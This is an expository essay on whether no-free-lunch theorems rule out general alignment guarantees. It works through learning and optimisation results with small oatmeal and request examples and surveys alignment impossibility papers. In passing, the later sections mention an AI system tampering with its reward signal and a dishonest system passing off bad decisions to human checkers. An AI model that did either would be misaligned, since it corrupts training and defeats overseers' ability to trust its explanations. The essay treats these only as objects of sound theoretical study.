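# No-free-lunch theorems as objections to alignment guarantees over all possible worlds

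## The objection and the terms it uses

No-free-lunch theorems are mathematical results about any procedure that learns from a finite set of examples and gives answers for cases outside that set. When every logically possible problem counts equally, all such procedures have the same average error, and each one fails on some problem where another succeeds. David Wolpert published the first versions for machine learning in the early 1990s, and Cullen Schaffer followed in 1994 with what he called a conservation law for generalization performance.

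Some writers on AI safety conclude that because no learning procedure works in every possible world, no procedure for making AI systems behave as intended can carry a general guarantee. Others reply that the theorems have little bearing on alignment because the actual world is far more orderly than most of the worlds the theorems average over.

### Three days of oatmeal

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give a version of the theorem small enough to check by hand. Every morning someone gets a bowl of oatmeal and guesses, before tasting it, whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N). The only evidence is whether the earlier bowls were tasty. Over three days there are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN.

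A prediction rule assigns a guess to every possible record: the empty record on day one, T or N on day two, and TT, TN, NT or NN on day three. With two possible guesses for each of these seven records, there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. A rule's error in a history is the share of its guesses that are wrong. The table shows how many of the three guesses are wrong for three of the 128 rules.

| History | Always guess T | Guess T, then repeat yesterday | Guess T, then the opposite of yesterday |
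|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Each column has one 0, three 1s, three 2s and one 3, and the same holds for the other 125 rules. Every rule therefore has error 0 in one history, 1/3 in three, 2/3 in three, and 1 in the last. The average is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1) / 8 = 1/2, the same as for a coin toss.

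For any rule, the pattern of right and wrong guesses determines the history. If the rule first guesses T and is wrong, then day one was N. That fixes the rule's guess for day two, and whether that guess was right fixes what happened on day two, and so on to the end. The eight possible patterns therefore match the eight histories one to one. A different rule may match them differently, but each pattern still goes with exactly one history. The number of histories with a given number of errors is therefore the same for every rule.

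Most people would rather use "repeat yesterday" than its opposite. Nothing in the count supports them.

### Learners, worlds and guarantees

A *learner* is a rule that turns finite data into answers for cases not in the data. All 128 oatmeal rules are learners, including the one that guesses T regardless of the evidence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald stress that a rule that takes two bad bowls as a sign that the next will be good is as much a learner as one that expects a third bad bowl. They also stress that the theorems concern only learners whose sole input is data. The theorems therefore do not directly cover reasoning with informal elements, such as much everyday and scientific judgement, or a procedure that also takes an explicit assumption about the problem as input.

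A *world* is one possible version of the problem, which specifies the inputs that occur and the right answer to each. The technical literature calls this a "learning situation" or "environment". In the oatmeal problem, a world is one of the eight histories. In a harder problem, it may be a probability distribution over inputs and their answers. A world is usually much smaller than a universe, because it settles only one learning problem.

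The data usually fit more than one world. After two tasty bowls, TTT and TTN are both still possible, and a learner has to choose between them. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one extension of the data to another that fits equally well. "Bias" here does not imply unfairness. Hansen (2017), in *Minimally Naturalistic Artificial Intelligence*, points out that there are infinitely many ways to extrapolate a set of data, that any of them might be the one that generated it, and that preferring some lowers performance in environments that follow the others. "Repeat yesterday" has a bias towards persistence, so all its guesses are wrong in the history NTN.

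Treating the eight histories alike means assuming a *uniform distribution over worlds*, in which each has probability 1/8. One could instead assume another distribution, or none, and the kind of guarantee a learner can have depends on this choice. A *worst-case guarantee* holds in every member of a set of worlds, including the least favourable. An *average-case guarantee* concerns expected performance under a stated probability distribution. Performance on the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose that TTT has probability 0.9 and the other seven histories share the remaining 0.1 equally. "Always guess T" then has an expected error a little under 6 per cent, but it is wrong every day if the history is NNN.

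Both kinds of promise about a rule depend on which worlds they cover. Let W be the four histories with at most one bad bowl. Within W, "always guess T" never has an error above 1/3 and averages 1/4, while the other two rules in the table each reach 2/3 and average 5/12. Now let W be the six histories in which the taste changes at most once. "Repeat yesterday" now does best, with a worst-case error of 2/3 and an average of 7/18, while "always guess T" has a worst-case error of 1 and an average of 1/2.

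An *alignment method* is a procedure of training, testing or design meant to make an AI system do what its overseers intend. An *alignment guarantee* then has this form:

> For every world in set W, method M yields acceptable behaviour.

A weaker version adds "with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ is a small tolerated chance of failure. Claiming such a guarantee without specifying W leaves out most of its content. If W contains only the test cases, the guarantee may be easy to establish but nearly worthless. A guarantee over every logically possible world would be very valuable, but the no-free-lunch theorems may make it impossible to obtain.

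### The argument

With these terms the objection takes three premises.

1. No learner beats another when all worlds count equally, and every learner fails in some world where another succeeds.
2. An alignment method is a learner in the relevant sense, since it goes from finite training and testing to conduct in cases that nobody has trained on or tested.
3. A real guarantee must cover all possible worlds.

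Therefore no alignment method can carry a guarantee, and there are no grounds for preferring one method to another.

The first half of premise 1 is the *equal-average theorem*. The second half is the *no-universal-learner theorem*, which requires no weighting of worlds. The oatmeal table illustrates both. It illustrates the second in NNN, where "always guess T" is wrong three times out of three and "always guess N" makes no mistakes. Both theorems are proved for the problems they describe, so a critic can dispute little about premise 1 except how to read it.

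The case for premise 2 is that overseers can never show a system everything it will meet. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds its framework on this idea, though it does not aim to show that alignment is impossible. Its central proposal is to "reduce alignment to generalization". Since nobody can write down the full intention behind an instruction such as "drive safely and comfortably", the paper replaces that intention with a large family of specific requirements, each with its own measure of loss, distribution of situations and threshold for what is acceptable. Training exposes the system to some of these requirements, and the question is whether it also satisfies the others.

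Their driving example shows why the step is hard. A car that learns by imitating human drivers will copy their habit of rolling through stop signs. It can also improve its average score by predicting routine trajectories on wide roads more exactly while getting worse at rare hazards, because the hazards hardly affect the average. As in the oatmeal example, but with higher stakes, many different policies fit the training data well and behave differently in the situations that matter.

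Still, premise 2 is less secure than it looks. An engineer who inspects a system's internal computations or proves something about its code uses more than a record of inputs and outputs, and it is unclear how far such work fits the definition of a data-only learner. Training also starts from choices, such as an architecture, a body of human text and a list of requirements, that a defender of alignment methods could count as assumptions about the world. The objector can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that anything a person fixes in advance works as an inductive bias. The combined procedure is then still a learner with a bias, and that bias will not suit some worlds.

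Premise 2 also requires that some worlds match on all the training data but differ in what is acceptable afterwards. If one response is acceptable in every world that remains possible, the theorems are no obstacle. Refusing every request might come close to being such a response in some settings, but a system that did so would be useless.

Premise 3 rests on two different arguments, which objectors do not always separate. The first starts from our ignorance of which worlds are likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report Wolpert's view that users of a learning algorithm have no formal justification for it unless they can show that the distribution of worlds favours it. On this view, a guarantee has to cover every world because nobody has justified leaving any out. The second argument starts from the harm that failure could cause. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) holds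 that safety calls for worst-case guarantees, which researchers model as games against an ideal adversary. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) assumes that an agent counts as safe only if it provably causes no catastrophic harm on any possible input.

Yao's assumption is demanding, but it covers less than premise 3. It ranges over all inputs but fixes what counts as harm, so its W contains only the worlds that share that standard. Premise 3 also lets the right answers vary without limit. Someone can accept that a safe system must withstand every input an adversary might devise and still deny that it must behave well in worlds where, say, overseers' wishes reverse at random from day to day.

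### Two conclusions of different strength

The argument's conclusion conflates two claims. The stronger claim is that all alignment methods are equally good, so there is no reason to choose one over another. The weaker claim is that no alignment method works in every world.

Wolpert summarized his results as showing that "all learning algorithms are equivalent", on average. He accepted the consequence that cross-validation, which chooses among candidate predictors by testing them on held-out data, has as much formal justification as "anti-cross-validation", which would choose the one that does worst. Applied to alignment, the same reasoning implies that rewarding an AI system for what its overseers approve of would be no better than rewarding it for what they disapprove of. Wolpert's claim concerned what anyone can establish without assumptions about the world, and he did not claim that algorithms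 perform equally well in practice.

The argument reaches its strong conclusion only if all worlds are weighted equally, and premise 3 does not establish that. Requiring a guarantee to cover every world does not determine how much each world should count when two methods are compared. A worst-case comparison cannot justify the conclusion either. Every oatmeal rule fails completely in at least one of the eight histories, so all 128 rules tie, but only because the criterion is too coarse to rank them. *What are the no free lunch theorems* reports a similar view from the alignment researcher David Dalrymple, who holds that the problem is trivial under worst-case conditions and needs added constraints before it has an interesting solution.

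The weak conclusion holds without any weighting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, who reject the strong claim, accept the weak one for learners. They agree that every data-only learner does badly in some world where another data-only learner does well, so unlearnability cannot explain the first learner's failure.

The weak conclusion also doesn't imply that all methods are equally good. In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020), the philosopher Gordon Belot proves two kinds of result about predicting sequences. In one kind, every learner has an "evil twin" that succeeds in a separate set of worlds. In the other, every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same worlds and some others, so no learner is best. Results of this second kind rule out a universal method but leave good reasons to prefer some methods to others. If alignment methods are like that, it makes sense to keep looking for better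 ones even though the search has no end.

### Who holds it and who rejects it

Writers tend to assert only parts of the argument. In a survey meant to guide AI safety research, Brcic and Yampolskiy treat the no-free-lunch theorems as basic to the limits on induction, but they concede that free lunches appear when a problem has more structure. Yao contends in a preprint that for any countable list of alignment techniques, some policy escapes them all, though the proof uses a diagonal construction rather than a no-free-lunch theorem. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to capability, arguing that no notion of "general learning" is independent of a distribution of tasks.

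*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) rejects the sceptical reading of the theorems, arguing that this reading ignores the structure of the world and so contradicts experience. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) questions the theorems' broader message on the ground that a preference for simple answers is enough for learning wherever the data are simple. On capability, AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, argues that a general AI system has to perform well only in our universe. A contributor to the forum LessWrong who writes as .CLI asked whether the theorem means that no single alignment technique would always work, and answered "probably not", because alignment problems are only a subset of the problems over which the theorem averages.

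These replies are mostly objections to the step from premise 1 to the real world, not to premise 1 itself. The two theorems in that premise rest on different assumptions, and how well the replies work depends on those assumptions.

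## What the theorems prove

The three-day oatmeal problem is about predicting the next item in a sequence. Schaffer and Wolpert proved their results for classification, in which a learner sees some inputs with their correct answers and has to predict the answers for other inputs.

### Eight bowls, six of them tasted

Sterkenburg and Grünwald adapt the oatmeal example to this setting. Before tasting a bowl, someone can now check whether it is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. Writing each of these three features as 0 or 1 gives 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl, from 000 to 111. Suppose these features determine whether a bowl is tasty. A world is then one way of labelling each of the eight kinds T or N, so there are 2⁸ = 256 worlds.

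Suppose the learner has tasted every kind except 110 and 111, and all six were bad. Four worlds fit these data. The table shows these worlds beside the answers of one learner, which predicts that 110 is bad and 111 is tasty.

| Kind of bowl | Learner's answer | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The six tasted kinds | N | N | N | N | N |
| 110 | N | N | N | T | T |
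| 111 | T | N | T | N | T |
| Error on the untasted kinds | | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The learner's average error on the two untasted kinds is (1/2 + 0 + 1 + 1/2) / 4 = 1/2. Any other learner must also answer NN, NT, TN or TT. Each of these answers is completely right in one world, half right in two and completely wrong in one, so the average error is again 1/2.

The average error would be the same if some of the six bowls had been good. The six tasted kinds have 2⁶ = 64 possible records, and each record leaves four worlds open, with an average error of 1/2 among them. The average over all 256 worlds is therefore also 1/2.

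With any finite number of inputs, giving all labellings equal weight is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each input's label. The labels in the data therefore carry no information about the unseen ones, so however much data the learner has, its guess at an unseen label is wrong half the time. Its expected error rate over many unseen inputs is also 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that a 1995 reconstruction by Rao and colleagues found Schaffer's conservation law to be equivalent to this fact.

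The theorem also covers worlds in which the right answer is partly a matter of chance. Such a world gives each input x a probability p(x) that the answer is T. Uniform weighting now means that p(x) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently for each x. A guess of T is wrong with probability 1 − p(x) and a guess of N with probability p(x), and both average 1/2. In symbols, for every learner A, every distribution of inputs, and every sample size n smaller than the number of inputs:

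> E_W E_S [ error of A(S) on inputs outside S ] = 1/2

Here E_W is the average over worlds W under the uniform distribution, E_S is the average over samples S of n examples from W, and A(S) is the full set of answers that A gives after seeing S.

The words "outside S" matter because, if the error covered all eight kinds of bowl, a learner that remembered the six it had tasted would average 1/8, while one that contradicted its data would average 7/8. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) says he leaves out the seen inputs because the ability to reproduce training data is usually not of interest and could make results misleading. In large problems, counting the seen inputs often makes little difference. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound by Roos and colleagues for inputs with 40 yes-or-no features, where all combinations are equally likely. With fewer than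 a million examples, the two error measures differ on average by less than about one in a million.

How mistakes are scored matters more. Wolpert notes that the theorem needs conditions on the loss function, which sets the penalty for each kind of mistake, and that free lunches can appear when those conditions fail. The calculations above penalize every mistake equally. Suppose instead that the penalty is 10 for eating a bad bowl and 1 for passing up a tasty one. Under uniform weights, "always guess N" now has an average penalty of 0.5 per bowl and "always guess T" an average penalty of 5. A cautious rule can therefore beat a reckless one when a harmful action is far worse than a needless refusal, even if every world counts equally.

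### Random worlds, not random inputs

The theorem allows any distribution of inputs, though it is often misread as applying only to a system that receives random noise. It therefore can't be dismissed on the grounds that real photographs or user requests don't look like noise. Suppose that nine in ten of the untasted bowls are of kind 110 and one in ten is of kind 111. The learner in the table now has errors of 0.1, 0, 1 and 0.9 in the four worlds, which still average 1/2. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that Wolpert and Schaffer both left the distribution of inputs open and put uniform weights only on the answers.

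The randomness is in which world is the actual one. A world in the average can be perfectly orderly, like World 1, where every bowl is bad. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) notes that the average also includes worlds that attach labels to inputs "without any system". When there are many inputs, these worlds vastly outnumber the orderly ones.

A good reply to the theorem therefore has to show that the right response to an unseen request depends in some regular way on the right responses to the requests in the training data. Patterns in users' requests alone are not enough.

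### Searching for a good solution

*No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves a counterpart for optimisation, where the task is to find a good solution among many candidates. A cost function f gives each candidate in a finite set X a cost from a finite set Y. There are therefore |Y| to the power |X| cost functions, and these correspond to the possible worlds. A search algorithm has no information about f except the costs of the candidates it has already tried, and it uses these to choose the next one.

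Let L(f, m, a) be the list of costs that algorithm a has found after trying m different candidates on f. Let c be any way of scoring such a list, for instance by the lowest cost in it. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state the theorem in a form equivalent to this one, for any two algorithms a and b, any score k, and any m up to the number of candidates:

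> Σ_f δ(k, c(L(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(L(f, m, b)))

The sum runs over all cost functions, and δ is 1 when its two arguments are equal and 0 when they are not. Each side is therefore the number of cost functions on which an algorithm scores exactly k. Since these numbers are equal for every k, the two algorithms have the same average, best and worst scores.

The proof is a counting argument. Let f be a cost function that assigns each candidate in a finite set X a cost from a finite set Y, and pick any list of m costs. A deterministic algorithm that never repeats a candidate always starts with the same one, and the first cost on the list fixes the value of f there. That value determines the second candidate, where the second cost fixes f, and so on. After m steps, f is fixed at m different candidates and can take any value at the rest, so exactly |Y| to the power (|X| − m) cost functions produce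 the list, whichever algorithm is used. Wolpert and Macready extend the result to algorithms that choose at random and prove a similar theorem for cost functions that change during the search.

The theorem for search assumes that the algorithm never returns to a candidate it has tried. Suppose there are four candidates, each with a cost of 0 or 1, so that there are 16 possible cost functions, and the search gets two tries. A search that tries two different candidates finds a 0 on 12 of the 16 functions, but one that tries the same candidate twice finds a 0 on only 8. Many practical algorithms revisit candidates, so Wolpert and Macready count only distinct evaluations. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that revisiting breaks a symmetry the theorem depends on. Wolpert regards the condition against revisiting as the analogue of leaving out the seen inputs in classification.

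Averaged over all cost functions, an algorithm that moves towards lower costs is no better at finding a low cost than one that moves towards higher costs. An algorithm that does better than random search on some cost functions must do worse by the same total amount on the others.

### Anti-cross-validation

Cross-validation chooses the candidate learner that does best on held-out data, and anti-cross-validation chooses the one that does worst. In *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, Wolpert (1996) showed that anti-cross-validation has the lower expected error on unseen inputs in "as many" worlds as cross-validation does.

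His 2020 chapter explains this with two scientists, A and B, who have the same data and the same list of favourite learners. A applies cross-validation to the list and B applies anti-cross-validation. Because the list never changes, each scientist follows a fixed rule for turning data into answers. The theorem requires nothing more of a learner, so A and B must have the same average error on unseen inputs.

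Suppose the list contains only "always guess N" and "always guess T". After six bad bowls, A answers N for both untasted kinds and B answers T for both. In the four remaining worlds, A's error rates are 0, 1/2, 1/2 and 1, while B's are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

Wolpert applies the same reasoning to track records. Suppose Professor Smith's search algorithms have beaten Professor Jones's on most past problems. Jones does better from now on in as many worlds as Smith does, again weighting each world by the size of the difference. If every world counted equally, an alignment method's record of passing most of its tests would likewise be no evidence that it will do better than another method in future.

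Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer B's procedure. But he claims that the preference for A rests on an assumption about how the candidate learners relate to the distribution of worlds, and that nobody has yet formalized this assumption.

Still, two methods with equal average error can differ greatly in how much one can lose to the other. Suppose we choose among 1,000 fixed classifiers, each a complete set of answers for all inputs, by counting their errors on 10,000 examples. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prove a bound which implies that, in every world, the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the examples has an expected error within about 0.02 of the best available, and the one with the most mistakes is within about 0.02 of the worst. If there are so many inputs that leaving out the seen ones makes no real difference, picking the classifier with the most mistakes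 can never beat picking the one with the fewest by more than about 0.04, but it can lose by more than 0.9. The averages are equal only because, under uniform weights, worlds in which any of the 1,000 classifiers is much better than a coin toss are extremely rare, and the better method's large gains there are offset by a great many tiny losses in other worlds.

Wolpert and Macready call this kind of asymmetry a "head-to-head" distinction. The three-day oatmeal table has a small one. Although both rules average 1/2, "guess T, then repeat yesterday" makes two fewer mistakes than "always guess T" in the history NNN and never makes more than one extra mistake in any other history. Wolpert speculates that such distinctions might eventually provide a rationale for cross-validation. However, he does not accept bounds like the one above as a reason to prefer a learner, because they hold the world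 fixed and average over possible data, while someone choosing a learner knows the data but not the world. This disagreement is part of an old dispute between Bayesian and non-Bayesian statisticians, which the no-free-lunch theorems do not resolve.

### Every learner fails somewhere

*Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019), a blog post, complains that researchers often cite Wolpert's 1996 paper for the claim that no single method can be the best at everything. According to the post, the paper's lesson is that nobody can learn from data without making assumptions. The claim those researchers want is closer to the no-universal-learner theorem. A well-known version is in the 2014 textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David:

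For any learner and any sample size n that is at most half the number of possible inputs, there is a world in which some classifier makes no errors, but the learner ends up with an error rate of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

"Error" here covers all inputs, including those in the sample.

To prove this, choose a set C of 2n inputs and consider worlds in which only these inputs occur, each with the same probability. C has 2^(2n) possible labellings. A sample of n examples leaves at least half of C unseen. By the coin argument, the learner's average error on the unseen part, taken over all labellings, is 1/2. Even if it is right on everything it has seen, its average error on the whole of C is at least 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so for at least one labelling, f*, the learner's expected error is 1/4 or more.

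The probability bound follows from the expected error, which is at least 1/4 in the world with labelling f*. Let q be the probability, over samples, that the learner's error in that world is at least 1/8. The error is at most 1 in those cases and below 1/8 in all others, so 1/4 ≤ q + (1 − q)/8, which gives q ≥ 1/7.

Another learner, which outputs f* whatever the data, makes no errors in that world. It is right only by luck, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that a more ordinary learner can also succeed there. Empirical risk minimisation picks, from a given hypothesis class, the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the data. It can fail in this world with one hypothesis class and succeed with another that suits the world better.

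The proof uses a uniform average only to show that a bad world exists. The theorem assigns no weights to worlds, so it still holds if some worlds are more probable than others. But it does not show that the bad world is at all likely, and the bad world may be different for different learners.

The restriction on sample size is weak. With 40 yes-or-no features, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs, so the theorem covers samples of up to about 550 billion. A larger C gives a stronger result. If C has 100n inputs, the learner sees at most one per cent of them, and its expected error in some world is at least 0.495.

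A stronger restriction is that the possible worlds must include every labelling of C, a set of 2n inputs. If no set of 2n inputs meets this condition, the proof fails. Sterkenburg and Grünwald remark that it is not hard to construct artificial learning problems that have a universal learner. The simplest is a problem with only one possible world.

### The evil twin and the better rival

Belot's results need no weights either. In the simplest setting of *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, the sequence of oatmeal days never ends, and a learner succeeds in a world if all its guesses are right from some day on, however many mistakes it made before then.

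The evil twin of a learner sees the same data and always makes the opposite guess. In any world where the learner is eventually always right, the twin is eventually always wrong, so they never both succeed in the same world. The same argument holds under a looser standard that lets a learner make mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of its guesses that are wrong shrinks to zero.

Every learner has a rival that succeeds in all the same worlds and at least one more. For example, "always guess T" succeeds in every world that is all T from some day on, but it is wrong every day in the world NNN… A rival that guesses N until the first tasty bowl and T from then on succeeds in NNN… It also succeeds wherever "always guess T" does, because in any world that contains a T, the two rules make the same guesses after the first tasty bowl. The same construction improves any learner. For each learner,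 there is a world in which it is wrong every day. A rival that predicts that world for as long as the record matches it, and otherwise copies the learner, succeeds in that world and wherever the learner does. The rival is also wrong every day in some world, so it can be improved in the same way, without end. Belot's general construction adds infinitely many new worlds at once, and he quotes an early version of the idea by the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

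The rival succeeds in every world where "always guess T" does and in one more, so no choice of weights can make the rival worse by Belot's standard. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald observe, this contradicts the claim that all learners are equal.

The theorems don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. The rival's extra success comes with mistakes elsewhere. For example, it gets the first day wrong in TTT…, where "always guess T" is right. Over three days, such mistakes exactly cancel the gains, and both rules average 1/2. Belot's standard ignores any finite number of mistakes, so these don't count against the rival. Ignoring them is reasonable only where early mistakes do little lasting harm.

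Belot also shows that success is rare. Each finite record leads a learner to expect one continuation, and there are only countably many finite records. A learner therefore succeeds in countably many worlds and fails in uncountably many. If the worlds and the learners must both be computable, the sets of worlds where a learner succeeds and where it fails are both countably infinite, so Belot needs a subtler measure of size to show that failure is still far more common.

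### What each theorem assumes

Beyond the restriction to data-only learners, the results rest on quite different assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Result | Assumption about worlds | Measure of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average, classification | Every labelling is possible and has equal weight; inputs may follow any distribution | Errors on unseen inputs, all equally costly |
| Equal average, optimisation | Every cost function is possible and has equal weight | Any score that depends only on the costs found at distinct candidates |
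| No universal learner, textbook form | Every labelling of some set of 2n inputs is possible; no weights | Errors on all inputs, seen and unseen |
| Evil twin | No weights; the twin's worlds never overlap with the learner's | Right from some day on, or wrong with vanishing frequency |
| Better but no best | No weights; worlds are infinite sequences | The same as for the evil twin |

A critic who rejects equal weights has therefore answered only the results in the first two rows.

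### Other distributions that keep the average equal

Uniform weights are sufficient for an equal average but not always necessary. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report that Rao and colleagues proved conservation of performance for a wider class of distributions, all of which retain a certain symmetry.

For example, suppose that the two untasted kinds of bowl, out of the eight, always have the same label, which is T or N with equal probability. Worlds 2 and 3 then have probability zero, so the distribution is no longer uniform. A learner that answers NT has an error of 1/2 in both remaining worlds. One that answers NN has an error of 0 in World 1 and 1 in World 4. Both learners still have an average error of 1/2. The tie requires only that each unseen label, taken by itself, is equally likely to be T or N given the data.

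Tasting a seventh kind would break this tie, because it would reveal the label of the eighth. Only the uniform distribution preserves the tie no matter which seven kinds are tasted. For the tie to hold, any two worlds that differ in a single label must be equally probable. Since changing one label at a time can turn any world into any other, all worlds must then be equally probable.

Wolpert also proves that all search algorithms perform equally well on average when every distribution over cost functions counts equally, because by symmetry every cost function then has the same average probability. He concludes that showing the real distribution to be non-uniform is not enough to determine which algorithm to use. His argument depends on weighting all distributions equally, which is as open to question as weighting all worlds equally.

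Schumacher, Vose and Whitley (2001) proved exactly when a no-free-lunch result holds for optimisation. A set of cost functions is *closed under permutation* if shuffling any function's costs among the candidates always gives a function in the set. When all functions in a set are equally probable, all search algorithms perform equally well on average, by every performance measure, if and only if the set is closed under permutation.

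The possible locations of a coin hidden in one of four boxes form such a set. Whatever order a search opens the boxes in, it is equally likely to find the coin on the first, second, third or fourth try, so it needs 2.5 tries on average. If the coin cannot be in the fourth box, a search that opens that box last needs 2 tries on average, and one that opens it first needs 3.

Igel and Toussaint extend the theorem to unequal probabilities. The tie still holds if and only if any two functions that take the same values the same number of times are equally probable. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) calls this condition "block uniformity". For instance, there could be a 10 per cent chance that all four boxes are empty, as long as the other 90 per cent is split evenly among the four possible places for a single coin. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations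 in Permutation-Based Optimization* (Sroka, 2026) is therefore slightly too narrow in stating that the guarantee holds only under uniform sampling from a set closed under permutation.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose f and g have the same costs in different places, and f is more probable. Algorithm a tries every candidate in a fixed order. Algorithm b tries them in a different order, chosen so that it finds the same list of costs on g that a finds on f. If the score rewards only this exact list, a succeeds with the probability of f and b with the probability of g, so a does better.

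Few sets of cost functions are closed under permutation. Four candidates with costs of 0 or 1 allow 65,535 non-empty sets of cost functions, and the formula in Igel and Toussaint's *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold* implies that 31 of them are closed. The fraction quickly becomes negligible for larger problems. A randomly chosen distribution over all cost functions has probability zero of satisfying block uniformity. Igel and Toussaint also argue that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to form closed sets, partly because a limit on how sharply costs can change between neighbouring candidates is enough to break closure.

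If the condition fails, it follows only that some algorithm beats another on some score, possibly by a tiny margin, and the failure does not show which algorithm is better. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

Closure under permutation also does not guarantee that all classifiers have the same average error. Suppose there are four kinds of bowl, exactly one of them tasty, and each is equally likely to be that one. After tasting one bad bowl, a learner that labels the other three "not tasty" has an error of 1/3, while one that labels all three "tasty" has an error of 2/3. A search for the tasty bowl, by contrast, takes the same average time in any order. Knowing that one label is more common than the other is enough to give some learners a lower average error than others.

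## Impossibility results stated for alignment itself

The no-free-lunch theorems belong to a larger family of results about what AI cannot do. Brcic and Yampolskiy sort these results into five categories by cause. Deductive results limit what anyone can prove or compute. Inductive results arise because finite experience fits many models. Indistinguishability results arise when different causes would produce the same data, however much data there is. The fourth category covers trade-offs between desirable properties, and the fifth covers problems whose solutions exist but take too many resources to reach.

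Brcic and Yampolskiy place both no-free-lunch theorems, for learning and for optimisation, under induction and describe them as a formal version of a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In a simplified form of the puzzle, every green emerald seen so far supports "all emeralds are green" exactly as well as "emeralds are green until some future date and blue afterwards". Rice's theorem, that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial question about what an arbitrary program computes, appears under deduction. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone does not reveal preferences appears under indistinguishability.

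The categories matter because they call for different remedies. An assumption about which worlds are likely can get around an inductive result but not a deductive one, which people avoid by restricting the programs they consider. Papers that claim to prove alignment impossible draw on several categories at once, and few of their theorems are no-free-lunch theorems in the strict sense, where the right answers vary from world to world.

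### Ten kinds of request

A strict no-free-lunch theorem for alignment is easy to construct. Suppose an assistant receives ten kinds of request. It can comply with or refuse each kind, and its overseers find exactly one of the two responses acceptable. A world specifies the acceptable response for every kind, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible worlds. The overseers give their verdicts on six kinds during training, and an alignment method turns these verdicts into a policy for all ten.

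Whatever the six verdicts are, 2⁴ = 16 worlds still fit them, because they don't determine the verdicts on the other four kinds. If the 16 worlds are equally probable, any set of answers for those four kinds contains two errors on average, so every alignment method has an expected error rate of one half outside its training set.

Fully acceptable behaviour looks even harder to guarantee. All four untrained answers are acceptable in only one of the 16 worlds, so no guarantee of full success can hold with a tolerated chance of failure δ below 15/16. With 20 untrained answers instead of four, the chance of full success is below one in a million.

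The argument is that the policy depends on the overseers' wishes only through the six verdicts, and that given those verdicts, each remaining wish is equally likely to go either way.

The result depends on the second step. Suppose everything else stays the same, but each untrained kind has a close relative among the trained ones, and the overseers want the same response to both with probability 0.9. A method that copies the relative's verdict then errs 10 per cent of the time, and one that reverses it errs 90 per cent of the time. Under the uniform distribution, the probability is 0.5, so learning that the overseers want the assistant to refuse to write a fraudulent email in English would give it no information about whether they want it to refuse the same email in French.

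The first step applies the objection's second premise to a small case, where the premise holds up better than one might expect. An engineer who can read the assistant's weights may learn exactly what it will do with a seventh kind of request, but not what the overseers want done with it. Inspection and proof reduce ignorance about the system, while the no-free-lunch argument depends on ignorance about what is acceptable.

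A method can avoid the first step by getting more information about the overseers' wishes, for example by having the assistant ask whenever it gets a kind of request it wasn't trained on. An assistant that always does this makes no errors in any of the 1,024 worlds, as long as someone is there to answer and the request can wait.

Brcic and Yampolskiy list one published result of this strict kind that bears directly on alignment. It concerns reward corruption, where the reward a system receives in training differs from the one its designers meant, perhaps because a sensor fails or the system tampers with the signal. They report a no-free-lunch proof that the problem has no solution without simplifying assumptions. The ten requests illustrate why. Suppose any of the six recorded verdicts may be false, and every pattern of true and false verdicts is equally probable. Then the record gives no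 information even about the trained kinds, and every method gets half of the ten wrong on average. They add that enough cross-checking of rewards avoids the problem under some assumptions.

Brcic and Yampolskiy also sketch their own theorem about explanations. Many explanations fit any one decision, so a person who cannot follow the whole computation cannot tell which explanation is true. A dishonest system with no information about the person checking it would be in a no-free-lunch setting, where no strategy for passing off bad decisions does better than another on average. But they point out that somebody built the system for a purpose and gave it information in the process, so structure in the world can help a deceiver as well as an overseer.

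### One safe function among very many

Yao's *The Alignment Trap*, a single-author preprint, starts from a similar problem, stated informally. People use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules for a task. According to Yao, a system learns a safety rule only from examples that mark the rule's boundaries, and nobody can supply a comprehensive set of examples without already knowing the full rule.

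People can recognise a handwritten 3 without being able to define one, and networks trained on their labels classify new digits very accurately. The argument would wrongly imply that such training fails, because judging cases takes less knowledge than stating the rule. The worry still has some force for situations so unusual that overseers have no settled judgement about them.

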